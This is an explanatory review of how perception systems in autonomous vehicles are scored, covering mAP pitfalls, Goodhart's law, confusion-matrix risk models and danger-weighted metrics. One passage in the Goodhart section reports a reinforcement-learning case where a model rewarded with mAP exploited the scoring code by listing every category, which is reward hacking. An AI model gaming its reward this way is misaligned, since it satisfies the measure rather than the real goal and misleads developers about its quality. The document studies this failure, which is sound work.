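Suppose a vehicle discards every detection with a confidence below 0.3, and there are ten cars on the road. Detector A finds nine of them with high confidence and misses the tenth, for an average precision of 0.90. Detector B finds all ten with no false detections, but gives three of them a confidence of only 0.2. Its average precision is 1.0, because the score depends on how the detections rank by confidence and not on the vehicle's threshold. B therefore scores higher, even though the planner would receive only seven cars from it, compared with nine from A.

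A developer who noticed this could lower B's threshold to 0.1 and get all ten. The case matters most when the developer chose the threshold for an earlier version of the detector, or when confidence drops in bad conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) instead propose testing, at a single threshold, whether the average confidence of several detectors in a stop sign is high enough while the vehicle still has room to stop. By their formula, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. The same detector could therefore pass on a dry road and fail on a wet one. In their experiments, mostly in simulation, fog and low sun degraded perception the most.

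False detections with low confidence barely lower average precision. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) studied software that outlines objects in everyday photographs. Switching to a gentler method of removing duplicates added 286 false detections and only five true ones, yet average precision did not fall. A planner that needed those five objects would also have to accept the 286 false detections.

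### Coverage

An object that annotators left out cannot count as a miss. Caesar and colleagues annotated 23 kinds of object in nuScenes, but the detection benchmark scores only ten classes. It merges similar kinds and drops those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. It does not score ambulances, police cars, wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals or debris.

Suppose detector A reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian and detector B reports nothing. Unless a scored pedestrian is close enough to match A's box, the box counts as a false positive and lowers A's score. B loses no points for missing the wheelchair user, so it scores better than A even though it gives its vehicle no sign that anyone is there.

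Dropping rare classes is reasonable for a research benchmark, since an average over a few dozen examples would be mostly noise. More annotation would help, but real roads also contain hazards that no dataset includes. Hoss thinks it is probably impossible to build everything that safe driving requires into the rules for labelling objects and counting errors.

### Rarity

Only 11.6% of the annotated nuScenes frames come from night drives. Caesar and colleagues found that a lidar detector's mAP was 36% lower at night than on the whole validation set, and that the mAP of two camera detectors was 55% and 58% lower.

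Suppose detector A scores 60% by day and 40% at night, and detector B scores 64% by day and 20% at night. If the overall score is a simple average over frames, A gets 57.7% and B gets 58.9%. B ranks higher even though its night score is half of A's. The real effect could be larger, since mAP pools objects instead of averaging frames, and the night scenes contain few objects.

An average like this is a good guide only if the test drives resemble future drives and all errors are equally serious. mAP weights all classes equally, which helps keep errors on rare classes from being averaged away, but it does not do the same for errors in rare conditions.

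### Selecting and training by score: Goodhart's law

These gaps exist even if nobody tries to raise the score. They become more serious when developers use the score to select or train detectors, because this favours anything that raises it, whether or not it helps the vehicle. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

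The regressional effect is the mildest. Anyone who selects for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the simplest model, the score equals real quality plus random noise. Suppose a carmaker compares a hundred detectors, and quality and noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. If the winner scores 3 points above average, its real quality is probably only about 1.5 points above average, and noise accounts for the rest. The winner is still the best choice on the evidence, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to deal with, because a carmaker that knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly.

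That reassurance depends on the kind of noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure very hard depends on how often extreme gaps between the measure and the goal occur. If they are common enough, further optimisation does harm rather than just ceasing to help. A detector that scores well but never detects wheelchair users would have such a gap.

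Extremal effects occur when selecting for a higher score reaches a range where the earlier relationship between score and goal no longer holds. In car-following simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. A team that had learned from weak detectors that more detections mean fewer crashes would waste effort raising the detection rate of strong ones.

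Training directly on a score can push a detector much further from the normal range. *VLM-R1* (2025) describes a general model for images and text trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to earn a higher reward. The reward was mAP. The standard scoring code skips any category with no real example in the image, so falsely reporting a giraffe did not lower the reward if the photograph contained no giraffes. The model learned to list every category named in its instructions, often with duplicate boxes. On a test that counted all 80 categories, its mAP fell from 14.2% before training to 11.8% afterwards.

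When the researchers added a penalty for surplus boxes, the same training raised mAP to 21.1%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists similar repairs, such as a penalty on box size and an overlap threshold that rises during training. These repairs stop a model from exploiting known flaws, but none of them gives more weight to a lead car than to a parked one.

The causal variant covers cases where someone raises the measure in a way that does not affect the goal. Jena and colleagues give an example from the detector DETR. Whenever the most likely class for a box was "background", meaning that nothing was there, DETR's developers replaced it with the next most likely class. This raised mAP by 2 points. The change gave the network no new information about the image but made it report 100 objects in every picture. A vehicle with a sensible threshold would discard most of these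 boxes, so the gain would probably be useless to it rather than dangerous.

The adversarial variant needs another party with different goals, such as a supplier whose contract pays a bonus for an mAP above 70%. The supplier could use the DETR trick, knowing that the carmaker will check only the mAP. An ordinary detection network does not qualify, because it has no goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the same four variants to language models and also set the adversarial one aside, on the grounds that the models in its experiments were not capable enough to manipulate their score deliberately.

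### When a perfect score would imply safety

A perfect score would imply safe driving if the annotations covered everything relevant and the planner drove safely whenever it had a true description of the scene. Piazzoni and colleagues write the vehicle's response as DP(W + E), where W is the real scene, E is the perception error and DP is the planner. If E is zero, the response is DP(W), and safety depends on the planner alone.

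A perfect mAP does not mean zero perception error. Even at the strictest nuScenes setting, a box almost half a metre off still counts as a match, and mAP does not measure errors in speed. In one simulation, a pedestrian walked across the vehicle's path and perception detected the person perfectly in every frame, which would have given an mAP of 100%. But it often failed to link one frame to the next and treated the pedestrian as a new object each time. When this happened in about half of the frames, the planner couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed or predict the path, and it did not brake.

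A perfect NDS comes closer, but only for the ten scored classes. The condition on the planner can also fail. In another simulation, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the vehicle failed the test even when it had the pedestrian's exact position.

### The case for simple scores

No detector has a perfect score, so developers need to know whether a better score usually means safer driving. There is good reason to expect that it does, because better sensors and more training data tend to reduce many kinds of error at once. Among the detectors that Caesar and colleagues compared, Megvii had the highest mAP, 52.8%, and lower errors than PointPillars on all five of the NDS's error measures. One exception was MonoDIS, which had the shortest gaps in tracking despite a much lower mAP than Megvii.

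Philion and colleagues added artificial errors to perfect object lists, such as shifted boxes, missing objects and phantoms. As the errors grew, the NDS worsened along with a score based on the planner's behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they spread the errors at random, so dangerous and harmless ones increased together, whereas real detectors may have blind spots. But Hoss notes that ordinary scores also predicted driving performance best in simulations by Schreier and colleagues.

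Simple scores also don't require anyone to decide in advance which objects are dangerous. Hoss warns that a tester who excludes a pedestrian far from the road may be excluding someone who is running towards it. A score that counts every miss equally would still count a failure to detect that pedestrian.

A large lead on a benchmark is fairly good evidence that a detector is safer, but a lead of a tenth of a point is almost none. Suppose detector A misses 5% of all objects and also 5% of the dangerous ones, while detector B misses 2% of all objects. B is more dangerous than A only if it misses dangerous objects at more than 2.5 times its overall rate, which would take a specific weakness, such as trouble detecting cars directly ahead. If B instead misses 4.9% of all objects, it is more dangerous if it misses dangerous objects at just over 1.02 times its overall rate.

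## Calculating the risk of breaking a driving rule from perception error rates

The effect of missing an object depends on what the planner does without it. An engineer who knows how often perception makes each kind of error and how the planner responds can calculate how often the vehicle will break a rule. The calculation replaces the sensors and perception software with a perception error model, which is a statistical description of their errors.

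The simplest model of this kind is a confusion matrix, which shows how often the perception system reports each class when the real object belongs to a given class. Precision and recall can both be calculated from the matrix, so it directly links these common scores to driving rules.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, developed the method on a small example. A car drives along a road of 65 cells, and there is a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. On the pavement is a pedestrian, some other object or nothing, and whatever is there stays there. The car has three rules:

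- If a pedestrian is there, stop in cell 56.
- If no pedestrian is there, do not stop in cell 56.
- Do not stop in any earlier cell.

In temporal logic, the rule against unnecessary stops is □(¬ped → ¬(cell 56 ∧ stopped)). Literal rules like these contradicted each other in the earlier crossing example when the pedestrian walked away, but they work here because no pedestrian moves.

At each time step, perception reports one of the three classes and the planner treats the report as true. If the report is "pedestrian", the planner aims to stop in cell 56. If it is "other object", the car slows to one cell per step and carries on. If it is "nothing", the car speeds up until it reaches its maximum speed. Speed can change by only one cell per step at a time. The main confusion matrix in the example is:

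| Report | Pedestrian really there | Other object really there | Nothing really there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method combines this matrix with the planner to make a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, for example a pedestrian. This selects one column of the matrix.
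2. List every state of the car, meaning every combination of cell and speed.
3. For each state, work out where the planner would take the car after each of the three possible reports.
4. Give each move the probability of the report that leads to it. If two reports lead to the same next state, add their probabilities.

For example, suppose a car with a maximum speed of 1 is in cell 55 and a pedestrian is on the pavement. The perception system identifies the pedestrian with probability 10/15, in which case the car stops in cell 56. If the system gives either of its other outputs, which has a probability of 2/15 + 3/15 = 5/15, the car enters cell 56 still moving.

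The probability of a complete drive is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Adding up the probabilities of all the drives that comply with a rule gives the probability that the car complies. Badithela and colleagues computed this sum with the program Storm, a probabilistic model checker that can handle chains with billions of states. If the engineer also knows how often a pedestrian is present, a weighted average of the results for the three columns gives an overall probability.

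### Speed, precision and recall

When a pedestrian was on the pavement, cars with a higher maximum speed were less likely to stop correctly. At a maximum speed of 1, only the report in cell 55 matters, so the car stops with probability 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has to brake at every step, because it covers 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells while stopping and so only just stops in cell 56. Reports of "pedestrian" and "other object" both slow it down. It needs one or the other nine times in a row, and then "pedestrian" at the last step:

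(12/15)⁹ × (10/15) ≈ 0.0895

This product is 0.0895, so the car stops for the pedestrian about 9% of the time. The published paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.895.

Speed has the opposite effect when there is no pedestrian. A car with a maximum speed of 1 wrongly stops for another object with probability 2/15, while a fast car stops only after several wrong reports. With the same perception system, a higher maximum speed therefore makes the car more likely to follow the rule against stopping when there is no pedestrian, but less likely to follow the rule to stop for one.

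The choice between precision and recall creates a similar conflict. Badithela and colleagues give formulas for building a matrix from any pair of values for the pedestrian class, on the assumption that the three scenes are equally common. For a maximum speed of 1, two possible settings give these results:

| Setting | Stops when a pedestrian is there | Does not stop when no pedestrian is there |
|---|---|---|
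| Recall 95%, precision 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Recall 70%, precision 95% | 70% | 98% |

The researchers found the same pattern at a maximum speed of 5. Maximising either recall or precision alone doesn't help. A detector that reports a pedestrian every time has a recall of 100%, but its car stops at every empty pavement. If it reports a pedestrian only when it is almost certain, its precision is near 100%, but the car drives past many real pedestrians. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall, the usual aim in safety-critical systems, is not always the best way to satisfy a specification.

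The method gives the probability of breaking each rule, but someone still has to decide how serious each violation is. Suppose a pedestrian is present on 5% of approaches. The high-recall setting breaks a rule on about 20% of approaches, compared with 3% for the high-precision setting. But the high-recall setting fails to stop for a pedestrian on only 0.25% of approaches, compared with 1.5%. High recall is the better choice if failing to stop for a pedestrian is more than about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, and most people would surely say it is.

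### Matrices by distance and by proposition

A single matrix averages over near and far objects, although near ones are usually easier to detect and matter more in the last moments before a stop. It also counts every object separately. If five pedestrians are waiting at a crossing and perception finds three, the matrix records two misses, even though detecting three would be enough to make the car stop.

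In 2023 Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, changed the matrix in both respects. They made a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance up to 100 metres. They also replaced object classes with propositions about the band as a whole, such as "there is a pedestrian". With one proposition for pedestrians and one for other obstacles, a scene has four possible labels: neither, pedestrian only, obstacle only, or both. Finding three pedestrians out of five then counts as correct.

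They tested the idea with YOLOv3, a camera-based detector trained on everyday photographs, using front-camera images from 85 nuScenes scenes. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians (20%) and 165 of 830 other obstacles (20%). Counted by proposition instead of by object, it was right in 22 of the 81 images with only pedestrians in that range (27%) and 158 of the 468 with only obstacles (34%). Another 20 images had both in that range. The detector never reported both in any of these, but it reported a pedestrian in five.

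The car complied with its rules only about 20% of the time at a maximum speed of 1, and less often at higher speeds. The researchers did not choose a strong detector and left out tracking, so their comparisons between matrices are more informative than these rates. At low speeds, splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability of compliance, and labelling by proposition also raised it. In tests on random matrices with different detection rates, compliance came close to 100% only when the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians.

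A higher probability isn't necessarily more accurate. The correction for distance is sound, because a detector's failures at 80 metres are weak evidence of how it will perform in the last 10. The proposition labels are accurate only if the planner needs no information beyond the proposition. If perception detects a person waiting on the pavement but misses another stepping into the road, "there is a pedestrian" is still correct. Engineers can add propositions for everything that changes the planner's response, but each one doubles the number of labels, so ten propositions give 1,024.

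Badithela and colleagues also discarded any detection that matched no annotated object, so their matrices leave out detections of objects that don't exist. In their calculation, a car approaching an empty crossing never stops because it falsely detects a pedestrian. The results therefore test whether the car stops when it should, but hardly test for unnecessary stops.

### From error rates to collision rates

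A Markov chain of this kind describes one manoeuvre in one place. Carmakers and regulators also want a figure for driving as a whole, such as the average number of hours between collisions. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Intel and Mobileye, derives such a figure from perception error rates. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and in this paper only collisions count as failures.

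Perception errors can be divided into two types. A Type I error makes the situation look more dangerous than it is, as when the perception system reports a phantom or places a car too close. A Type II error makes it look less dangerous, as when the system misses a car or places it too far away. An error leads to a collision only in a situation that is dangerous for that type. For example, a phantom could lead to a collision when another driver is following too closely behind, and a miss could lead to one when there is a stationary car ahead.

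Suppose perception makes λ errors of one type per hour, and a share p of driving time is dangerous for that type. If errors are equally likely at every moment, a share p of them will happen in dangerous situations, causing λ × p collisions per hour. Adding the two types gives:

collision rate = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂

The mean time between collisions is 1 divided by this rate. An engineer can also calculate the rate separately for different roads and speeds, then average the results, weighted by driving time.

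Most perception errors should not count towards λ. Oboril and colleagues include only safety-relevant perception errors, which change the planner's safety decision. If the planner uses the RSS safe distance, a Type II error about the car in front counts when:

perceived distance > RSS safe distance > real distance

A car that perception misses completely is treated as infinitely far away. With the earlier safe distance of 22.9 metres, reporting a car at 24 metres when it is really at 21 counts as an error that can break the rule. Reporting the same car at 22 metres does not count, because the planner would still brake. Missing a car 30 metres away does not count either, because it is beyond the safe distance.

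To estimate how often situations are dangerous, the researchers used highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They considered only cars following others in the same lane, and only misses. Phantoms mattered much less in this traffic, because even a full second of false emergency braking at 130 km/h would cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. The researchers called a situation dangerous if the car in front was braking, or if the following car was on course to reach it within five seconds.

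| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Share of that time in dangerous situations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About a fifth of driving time (0.199) was dangerous by this definition. To average 10⁶ hours between severe collisions, the perception system can have at most 10⁻⁶ / 0.199 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. From German accident statistics, Oboril and colleagues estimate that human drivers on motorways cause a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours. Matching that rate would allow one severe miss every 26,000 hours.

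The researchers also ran the calculation in the other direction, from measured misses to collision risk. They tested the lidar detector PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft, assuming the worst case, that every missed car was standing still. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total, or 12.1 missed frames per hour (printed as "per second" in the paper). Combining this rate with the motorway data, they estimated one severe collision every 0.4 hours.

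This detector had a recall of about 90%, and its error rate was more than two million times the target. Oboril and colleagues point out that a production vehicle would combine several sensors and do much better. Three misses are also too few for a reliable estimate, and the recordings did not come from motorways. But the calculation shows that a recall of 90% is of little help in judging whether a detector is good enough.

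### Repeated errors and moving pedestrians

The Markov chains assume that perception errors are independent from one step to the next. But the delay measurements of Mao and colleagues showed that real detectors often miss the same object in frame after frame. The independence assumption can therefore make the calculated risk too high or too low, depending on the planner.

The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable reports in a row to stop for the pedestrian. If the reports are independent, it stops 9% of the time. If perception instead gives the same report in all ten steps, that report is "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, and the car stops 67% of the time. In that case, assuming independence would greatly overstate the risk that the car fails to stop.

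Suppose a tracker keeps a pedestrian on the object list after one detection, and a single correct report in ten steps is enough for the car to stop. The probability that the car fails to stop is then (5/15)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049, if reports are independent, but 1 in 3 if perception repeats the same report at every step. Vehicles normally use trackers, so assuming independence is likely to underestimate their risk.

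The collision model has a similar problem because it counts every frame as a new situation. In the Lyft recordings, counting the 17 missed frames as three misses would lengthen the time between collisions from 0.4 hours to about 2.3. The frame count also depends on the frame rate, since the same miss lasts twice as many frames at ten frames a second as at five. A limit of 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ errors per hour therefore needs a definition of what counts as one error. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that one miss lasting 500 frames is very different from 100 misses lasting five frames each, although their model gives both the same error rate.

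Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, include duration in their model. The vehicle moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is travelling fast or slowly, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. When a hazard appears, perception may detect it immediately, late or not at all. The average delay before a late detection is 0.8 seconds in fast driving between junctions and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at junctions. A hazard may also disappear before the vehicle reacts, for example because the car in front speeds up again.

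The scenes in the Markov chains also never change. Suppose a car is in cell 50 at speed 5 when a pedestrian arrives. The car needs 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 cells to stop and has only six, so it cannot stop in time even with perfect perception. A chain can include arrivals like this, but the engineer then needs to know how often people step out and whether they react to the car. Badithela and colleagues leave moving scenes to future work.

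### Errors that are more common in danger

The collision formula assumes that perception errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Suppose a developer measures 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour in calm traffic and uses that figure for all driving. With dangerous situations making up 0.199 of driving time, the model predicts 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour. If misses are really ten times as frequent in dangerous situations, the collision rate is ten times higher:

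5.0 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.199 ≈ 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour

The vehicle would have a severe collision every 100,000 hours instead of every million. It would be somewhat worse than a human driver, although the calculation had made it look nearly eight times better.

Measuring misses over all driving reduces the mistake but does not remove it. The average miss rate would be 0.801 × 1 + 0.199 × 10 ≈ 2.8 times the calm rate, so the real collision rate would be 10/2.8 ≈ 3.6 times the predicted one. Dangerous situations affect the average less when they are rarer. If they made up a thousandth of driving time, the real collision rate would be 9.9 times the predicted one.

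Perception errors and danger are probably linked. Fog, for example, makes objects harder to detect and gives human drivers less warning. Popov and colleagues observe that an especially hazardous environment may also be especially hard for perception, and that perception failures can create hazards. If a vehicle fails to detect a slower car ahead, it keeps closing the gap, so a situation that was safe at first can become dangerous.

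The link can also work the other way, because the most dangerous objects are often close and easy to see. Oboril and colleagues defend a related assumption, that the miss rate does not depend on the vehicle's speed, by arguing that a sensor is no more likely to miss an object at a given distance when the vehicle is going faster. Misses at greater distances become relevant at higher speeds, but the researchers consider the assumption reasonable as long as the sensors reach beyond the required safe distance. Their argument is fair for speed, but it does not cover weather, darkness or heavy traffic.

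Even without such effects, the counting rule probably creates a link, because it counts only misses in which the real gap is shorter than the safe distance. Cars at short gaps are more likely than average to be closing in on the car ahead, so multiplying by 0.199, the share for all driving, may give too low a collision rate. On the other hand, the model assumes that every severe miss in a dangerous situation causes a collision, even if it lasts one frame and the cars are still almost five seconds apart, which would make the rate too high. The formula doesn't show which error is larger.

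The model of Popov and colleagues avoids the independence assumption in principle, because it uses the probability of overlooking a hazard that is present. An engineer can set a different value for each hazardous state. In one set of calculations, the planner responded perfectly to any hazard that perception detected on time. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. Reducing that chance to one in ten thousand made a serious accident ten times less likely. For the same chance of overlooking a hazard, serious accidents were more frequent between junctions than at them.

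These results are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting accidents. Popov and colleagues used real traffic data to estimate how often vehicles change state, but they had no good data for some other quantities, such as how often a late detection leads to an accident, so they tried a range of values. Measuring how often perception misses a hazard also requires many recorded hazards, which are much rarer than ordinary driving.

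### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Every number in a confusion matrix is an estimate from a limited sample. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, argue that a matrix split by distance can therefore make a vehicle look safer than it is. They replace each detection probability with a range, in three steps:

1. Divide the distances into bands.
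2. For each band, calculate a confidence interval for the average detection probability. To be 95% sure that all of ten bands are right, each needs an interval with 99.5% confidence.
3. Widen each interval to allow for changes within the band, since a detector may do better at 11 metres than at 19. A curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of how much to add.

In the YOLOv3 test, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians within 10 metres. This is a detection rate of 20%, but the 99.5% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 31% before the widening in step 3. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of those 152 are probably the same people in successive images.

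The model checker uses ranges instead of fixed probabilities, so it calculates the lowest and highest probability that the car follows the rule. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with the chosen level of confidence. The proof requires that the widening in step 3 is large enough and that the model of the car's motion and controls includes everything the real car could do.

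The researchers tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. A car travelling at 20 m/s approached a stationary car from 50 metres away and had to brake automatically when the detector YOLO11 recognised the obstacle. It crashed in 330 of 500 test drives, so the true probability of a safe stop was about 34%. The researchers also calculated this probability in several ways from 181,000 images taken on separate drives. The matrix with single estimates, like the one Badithela and colleagues used in 2023, never gave a result that included the true value, whatever the width of the bands. The full method gave a range that included it at every width, but without the widening, the range included it only for narrow bands.

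This makes the answer less precise. The range has to be widened more for wide bands, while narrow bands contain fewer images and so have larger confidence intervals. The final range may be too wide to show whether the vehicle is safe enough, though it is still better than a precise figure that is wrong.

The ranges also do not account for repeated errors, because the model still makes an independent draw at each step, with a probability that depends only on the state of the car. If a detector never recognises a particular vehicle, its detection probability for that vehicle is zero, which may lie outside the range for the vehicle's distance band. The confidence intervals apply only to the conditions in which the developer collected the images, so data from dry days cannot give a guarantee for fog.

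### Controllers designed for imperfect perception

A different response is to design the vehicle's controls to tolerate perception errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that follows another at a set distance. Its model of perception error includes random measurement noise and misses that persist. Perception switches at random, at fixed rates, between detecting the car in front and missing it.

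In their easier setting, misses last a quarter of a second on average and detections last two seconds, so perception misses the car 11% of the time. At ten frames a second, a car missed in one frame has a 68% chance of being missed in the next, compared with 11% if frames were independent.

Their controller uses the distance and relative speed of the car in front when perception detects it, and only an estimate of relative speed when perception misses it. The researchers choose the strength of each response by solving an optimisation problem, which guarantees that the average squared error in distance and speed stays below a limit in the long run. This is weaker than a guarantee against collisions. With a target gap of 5 metres and a limit of 1, for example, the probability that the gap is off target by 5 metres or more at a given moment is at most 1/25, or 4%.

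Yan and colleagues compared the new controller with three common alternatives: a standard car-following model, a set of fixed rules and a learned controller. All four kept a stable gap when misses were infrequent. In the hardest test, perception missed the car in front 43% of the time and that car kept changing speed. The new controller still kept the gap stable, but the other three did not, and the simulations included collisions. Two vehicles with the same miss rate can therefore differ greatly in safety, so an engineer cannot set one acceptable miss rate for all vehicles.

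The controller needs the rates at which misses begin and end, which the researchers note may change with weather, traffic and light. It also needs a signal when perception is missing the car in front, so that it can change mode. A tracker can provide that signal when a car it has been tracking suddenly disappears from the object list. But if perception has never detected the car, the object list looks the same as it would on an empty road, and the controller gets no signal to change mode.

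## Recorded-data scores that weight errors by danger

Calculating how often a vehicle will break a rule requires a model of the road, the planner and the perception errors. Developers who only want to compare detectors can use a simpler method that doesn't require running a planner. They score the detectors on recorded drives as usual, but weight each error by how dangerous it was at that moment. A missed car 10 metres ahead then counts more than a missed parked car 50 metres away.

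Researchers call this danger "criticality". A common measure, dating from 1972, is time to collision, the distance to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews the measures in use and analyses which suit which purpose. A weight can be as simple as one divided by the distance to the object, but most designs also use the object's course, the harm a collision would do, or the braking needed to avoid one.

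### Distance, course and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every car a weight κ between 0 and 1. It depends on the car's distance now (d), the distance at which it would pass if nobody changed speed or direction (r), and the time until then (t). The user sets a limit for each quantity, D, R and T, beyond which it adds nothing to the weight:

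κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²), and likewise κ_r from r/R and κ_t from t/T

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

Suppose the limits are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. A car 15 metres away that will pass at 10 metres in 4 seconds is halfway to each limit. Each part is then 0.75, and its weight is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98. A car 40 metres away and moving away has a weight of 0.

These weights replace the plain counts in precision and recall. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the cars the detector found, divided by the total weight of all real cars. Reliability-weighted precision is the total weight of the correct detections, divided by the total weight of all detections, so a false detection lowers this precision most when it appears close ahead. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is the critical average precision.

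Ceccarelli and Montecchi scored nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations when a match required the box centres to be within half a metre, and in 1,425 when they could be up to 4 metres apart. Weighting mostly reordered detectors that were nearly tied. In the four published examples, the detector with the highest average precision loses first place, but it had led by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The two camera detectors, far behind on average precision, stay in the last two places.

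The formula also has some odd effects. If the car in front is slightly slower than the vehicle, the two are on course to collide, so r is 0 and the weight is 1, even if the collision is minutes away. If their speeds are equal, the time to the closest point is undefined, and the weight depends only on distance. Three of the four printed examples set D to 20 metres. With that limit, a car 21 metres ahead at the same speed has a weight of 0, so a detector can miss it without penalty. But the RSS safe distance worked out earlier for 50 km/h was 22.9 metres, so at that speed the vehicle should already be braking.

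Safety-weighted recall also weights a detected car by its reported position and speed, not the real ones. Suppose two cars each have a real weight of 0.5. A detector misses one and reports the other as so close that its weight becomes 1. The detector's safety-weighted recall is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 100%, although it missed half of the real weight.

### Collision severity and lanes

Distance and time do not capture how much harm a collision would do. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, add this in four steps:

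1. Start from ordinary detection and tracking scores.
2. Predict the movement of each object for as long as the vehicle needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. A missed object is critical if it comes within the RSS safe distance in that time.
3. Estimate the speed of impact with each critical object. Multiply the score by 0.9 if the worst collision would do almost no harm, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.
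4. Lower the score further if perception detected objects late.

The demonstration of the score used a scene from the KITTI dataset, with speeds raised to make a collision possible. The perception system detected five of nine objects and made no false detections, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. It missed a cyclist in danger, so the safety score was 0.

Of three detectors tested in a simulated motorway scene, RRC had the lowest mAP but the highest safety score. It found only 4% of the objects and had an mAP of 0.04, but its safety score was 0.19. YOLOv3 found 23% of the objects, with an mAP of 0.21 and a safety score of 0.14. Volk and colleagues attribute RRC's higher safety score to its finding more of the cars that mattered. All three safety scores fall in the band they label "insufficient, high risk of fatality".

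EPSM, which Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues published in December 2025, succeeds this score and replaces its fixed steps with smooth curves. Criticality is almost 1 when a collision is one second away and almost 0 at four seconds. Near misses and vehicles approaching from behind also count, and a pedestrian is critical within the distance they could walk in four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, the model gives a 5% chance of death and an 80% chance of death or serious injury, which EPSM converts to a severity of 0.64 out of 1. The weight of an error is its criticality times its severity. The worst error counts 16 times and the next worst four times, so that many good detections don't hide one dangerous miss.

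EPSM also scores lane detection, because a vehicle that misjudges its lane can hit a car it would otherwise have passed. It combines the object score and the lane score so that the worse one dominates:

S = 1 − [((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 combine to give 0.39, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. The combined score then falls if a missed object is inside the lane the vehicle has detected, and rises slightly if correct lane detection would keep the vehicle clear of that object.

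Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated crashes from the DeepAccident dataset. In one crash, perception missed a car coming from the left that was about to hit the vehicle. Over 28 frames, the object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across all the crashes, the average F1 score for objects was 0.97 and the average EPSM was 0.55.

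The test shows that the scores can differ widely, but not how often they do on the road. Every scenario contained a crash, and the errors came from a statistical sensor model instead of real detectors. Gamerdinger and colleagues found that better perception corresponded to higher safety scores in most scenarios.

### Covering the near side of an object

A detector can find an object and still put it in a dangerous place. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, therefore require that the reported box cover the whole of the real object as seen from the vehicle, and that it be no farther away. If a box breaks this rule, its score depends on how badly. The version in Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, multiplies two quantities:

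- the share of the real object's outline, in the view from the vehicle, that the reported box covers
- the real distance divided by the reported distance, or 1 if the box is no farther than the object, averaged over the nearest point and the visible corners

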